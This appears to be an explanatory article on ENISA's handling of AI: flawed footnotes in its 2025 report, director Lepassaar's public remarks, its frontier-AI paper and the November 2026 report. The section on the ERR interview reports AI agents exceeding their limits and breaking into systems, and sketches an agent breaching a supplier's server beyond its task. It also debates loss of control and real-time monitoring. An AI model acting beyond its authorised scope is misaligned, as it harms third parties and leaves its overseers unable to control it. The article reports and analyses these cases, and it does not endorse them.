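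ENISA acknowledged "deficiencies" to Der Spiegel and took responsibility for them. It blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". That explanation is incomplete, because a minor revision should not produce a new web address. Perhaps an AI tool rewrote some footnotes when asked to tidy them, or perhaps staff used AI for more than editing. Dietrich told Der Spiegel that a single click would have exposed the problem.

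The wrong footnotes matter most where ENISA repeats other people's findings, as it mostly does on AI, because the cited source is the evidence and a reader who cannot open it has to rely on ENISA's account. A wrong footnote does not make the claim it supports false, and these errors give no particular reason to doubt the incident counts, which come from ENISA's dataset. The errors also got through the review by national authorities and industry partners.

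It is unclear whether the KnowBe4 footnote was among the 26, because ENISA's change log for December 2025 and January 2026 contains only the words "References edited". The sentence itself has the same wording in the corrected version as when Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quoted it in October 2025. KnowBe4's report is real, and its figure and dates match ENISA's, so AI did not invent this statistic, even if the original link was faulty.

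ENISA appears to have responded to the criticism in the next edition. It discloses limited use of AI for data collection and processing, but states that the 2026 report contains no AI-generated content and that every reference was accessible at the time of publication. The same check on the 2025 links would have caught the dead ones, but catching the error in the executive summary would have required comparing ENISA's sentence with KnowBe4's report.

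## What has Lepassaar said about AI threats?

Lepassaar said little about AI in public before 2026. Since then he has warned mainly that AI makes scams more convincing and helps attackers find software flaws faster than people can fix them. His emphasis has moved from the scams to the flaws. He also argues that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are exploiting freedom that people have given them, not escaping human control.

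### Brief remarks, 2023 to 2025

Lepassaar's quotation in ENISA's October 2023 press release on that year's Threat Landscape report doesn't mention AI, although the headline does. He said that trust in EU elections would depend on "cybersecure infrastructures" and on "the integrity and availability of information". The second phrase could cover deepfakes, but also a forged letter or a hacked results page. The release also warns about chatbots and deepfakes, but it presents those warnings as ENISA's, not as part of his quotation.

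A few months earlier, apparently in June 2023, he had spoken about protecting AI systems rather than about attackers' use of AI. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks* quotes him as wanting "the right balance between security and system performance".

There is little on record for 2024. The main source is an interview Lepassaar gave to the Associated Press nine days before the European Parliament elections began, reported in *Hacktivist attacks on Europe have doubled since 2023* (Gatopoulos, 2024). He talked mostly about Russia-linked disruption, and said that hacktivist attacks on European infrastructure had doubled between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. He mentioned AI in one sentence, passing on the assessment of national cybersecurity agencies and others, who had emphasised that "AI-enabled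 disinformation and information manipulation is a big threat". He gave no examples. The article also mentions deepfakes, but there the journalist is citing unnamed experts.

When the next two editions were launched, Lepassaar spoke about dependencies. In 2025 he described everyday systems and services as "intertwined", and in September 2026 he said that threats were becoming "more interconnected". ENISA separately predicts in the 2026 release that attackers will use emerging AI models more.

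### The March 2026 podcast

In Eastern Frontline's podcast conversation *Europe Under Cyber Attack*, Lepassaar told two members of the European Parliament, Reinis Pozņaks of Latvia and Jaak Madison of Estonia, that attackers were using LLMs in increasingly sophisticated ways and that "80% of phishing is AI enabled".

His statement was closer to the original finding than ENISA's 2025 executive summary was, because he spoke of phishing, not all social engineering. But he left out "reportedly" and "to some extent", and did not mention that the number came from a security company. His examples were also phone calls, such as "it's your daughter calling you to get help", whereas KnowBe4 had counted emails. Madison replied with cases of older Estonians who had lost tens of thousands of euros to callers posing as the police, which fraudsters can do without AI.

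Lepassaar also said that Russia and China were using AI models for very sophisticated attacks. ENISA's 2025 report makes a weaker claim, that state-linked groups use LLMs mainly as research assistants. He may have been thinking of information that member states share with ENISA in confidence, but he gave no example.

Later in the conversation he turned to software flaws, without linking them to AI. Much of the software in everyday products is "pretty crappy, it's riddled with vulnerabilities", he said, and more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities had been registered in the previous year. He compared them to holes in a garden fence: a hole too small to get through needs no repair, but one big enough for a dog may. He said, without giving a source, that attackers used to take about 30 days to work out how to exploit a new flaw and now take one or two, while organisations take months to install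 the fix.

Lepassaar advised the public to use two-factor authentication, keep backups, and stop whenever a caller or message pressures them to hand over a PIN code or a picture of an identity card. This advice is sensible partly because people can follow it without having to work out whether the voice on the phone is real.

Lepassaar does not appear to have commented publicly on the faulty footnotes in the 2025 edition. He referred to the Threat Landscape reports in the podcast, about two months after ENISA last corrected the references, but did not mention the errors. The acknowledgement to Der Spiegel and the 2026 disclaimer came from the agency.

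### ENISA turns to software flaws

In July 2026 ENISA published *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026), a paper on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It is almost entirely about finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws, mentions phishing only in passing, and contains no statement by Lepassaar. ENISA changed the subject partly because the models had improved. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, introduced in early 2026, as a substantial advance.

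To repair a flaw, someone must find and report it, the manufacturer must confirm that it is real, programmers must write and test a fix, and each customer must schedule the update. AI makes it much faster to find flaws and helps attackers turn them into working attacks, but confirming, testing and approving still depend heavily on people.

One company told ENISA that its catalogued vulnerabilities had risen from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it started using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day, roughly 90 times the previous quarter's rate. The company was examining its own security, so defenders' use of AI also adds to the number of flaws that people have to fix.

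Even publishing a fix can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. ENISA also warns that attackers are likely to have some working attacks before any fix exists. Because models can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, organisations can no longer assume that minor flaws are harmless. That weakens Lepassaar's comparison with the garden fence, since an attacker may get in by combining holes that are each too small to get through alone.

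ENISA's evidence about how fast attacks happen is uneven. It cites a trade news story for the claims that attackers can exploit a flaw within 15 minutes of its disclosure and that the median time from break-in to data theft is 72 minutes. It cites a company blog for attacks that exploit a flaw before a fix is available. The same reliance on industry figures caused problems with phishing.

In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, shut down their scheme for receiving vulnerability reports because they couldn't keep up with the volume and noise. Industry contacts have since told ENISA that AI-written reports are now much better. Maintainers therefore waste less time on worthless reports, but they have more real flaws to fix.

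ENISA fears that companies' approval procedures are too slow for attacks that take minutes. It says providers of critical services may have to let software install fixes without waiting for human approval, even though an automatic update can break a system. The paper also asks for human review of AI-assisted work. ENISA does not explain how an organisation can do both when it has only minutes to act.

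### The ERR interview

Lepassaar gave his fullest account of AI agents in an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR. Daily Baltic summarised it in English on 1 October 2026, entirely in paraphrase, so the wording is not his.

The interview followed reports that AI systems had apparently acted without human oversight and broken into companies that use AI. One reported case involved Australian government databases. In July 2026, AI agents had also exceeded their intended limits during testing. At the United Nations in late September, AI researchers and company executives warned that people could lose control of AI, which would put humanity in serious danger.

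Lepassaar said that this was not an accurate description of how agents work. His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is a program that uses an LLM in repeated cycles. It plans, acts, analyses the result and adjusts, until it reaches its goal. It is not conscious and does not act independently.
2. People set the goal and the limits within which the agent operates.
3. Trouble starts when people give an agent too much freedom, fail to account for what it can do, or make mistakes in its design. The loopholes that agents exploit are overly flexible instructions.
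4. The practical danger is in software security. Models trained on large collections of open-source code are very good at finding flaws and fairly good at exploiting them, while repairs take longer and need more human work. Criminals increasingly use such models to steal data or disrupt services.

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out whether outsiders can break into its website. The agent tries one method, fails, and queries the model for a next step. If a supplier's server is easier to break into, and nobody has told the agent to leave suppliers alone, it may break into that server too. On Lepassaar's account, the agent did what the company asked by a route the company forgot to rule out, so it has not rebelled.

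Lepassaar was more cautious about the fourth step than ENISA had been in a paper three months earlier. He described the models as fairly good at exploitation, whereas ENISA had written that they could run entire attack campaigns autonomously, from reconnaissance to data theft.

### Does human responsibility answer the worry about control?

Lepassaar's account is only a partial answer. He is right that an agent's behaviour has human causes, which matters for the law and for prevention. A company should not be able to excuse a break-in by blaming the AI. His account also suggests useful precautions, such as giving an agent access only to the systems it needs and testing it before use.

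But the warning at the United Nations was that people could lose control, which can happen even with something they designed. A computer worm is not conscious either, and its author may be unable to stop it once it has spread. To show that control is secure, Lepassaar would have to show that people can foresee the loopholes, or at least notice and stop an agent that has found one. His own list of causes includes people failing to account for what the tools can do. As the tools become more capable, that mistake becomes easier to make and does more harm.

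His account also focuses mostly on instructions. An agent's behaviour also depends on how a developer trained the model, and the business that uses it usually has no say in that. A model might ignore a clear instruction. ENISA's July paper gives more attention to training, calling on developers to train models to be "structurally constrained (stronger than a guardrail)". Training is still a human responsibility, but it belongs to a few AI companies, and better instructions from everyone else would not replace it.

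If Lepassaar is right that too much freedom causes trouble, defenders should tightly limit what their agents can do. But they will have to give some of their software more freedom if ENISA is also right that human approval is sometimes too slow. The two positions are compatible only if organisations can decide in advance which actions a program may take alone, and can reverse those actions when they go wrong.

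*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, addresses government policy. It calls for real-time monitoring of autonomous agents, investment in AI defences and less European dependence on American frontier models. Real-time monitoring would be useful even if every failure began with a human mistake, because someone would still have to notice the failure in time to act.

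None of this shows that agents have goals of their own or that the most serious warnings are correct. Lepassaar was describing how agents work now, while the speakers at the United Nations were warning about what AI could do. He could be right about current agents and still be wrong to dismiss those warnings.

### The November 2026 report

ENISA published its two-yearly report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU on 10 November 2026, and this time Lepassaar's accompanying statement mentioned AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı* carries a long version in Turkish. He said that recent developments in advanced AI models, together with cyber incidents in cooling systems across the EU, had exposed operational gaps. EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) quotes the end of the sentence in English as "the need for timely information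 sharing and coordination".

Lepassaar mentioned AI and the cooling incidents together, but did not say that attackers had used AI against the cooling systems. He also warned that household appliances could be the next target, according to Euronews' *ENISA-Chef warnt nach Kühlschrank-Hacks* (2026).

In the report, ENISA develops the argument of its July paper. AI is making flaws cheaper and faster to find, so the delays now come later, when people have to decide which flaws matter and fix them. Of the IT service management providers ENISA surveyed, 45 percent took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, as Zorz reports, and 43 percent had gone a full year without a cybersecurity assessment. These companies run systems for other organisations, so their delays also expose their customers.

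The patching figure partly supports what Lepassaar said in March. "Months" is accurate for nearly half of these providers, but the rest were faster. The figure is also more useful than the 80 percent for phishing, because slow patching leaves an organisation exposed whether or not the attacker uses AI, and is something the organisation can do something about.

Phishing is still part of ENISA's account. *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026) describes the report's warnings about convincing AI-written phishing messages, deepfakes and fraudulent websites, as well as faster discovery of flaws and AI-assisted malware.

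ENISA rates the overall threat to the EU as "substantial", unchanged from its previous assessment. The rating covers the two years to July 2026 but does not yet account for AI, because ENISA is still working out how much difference it makes.
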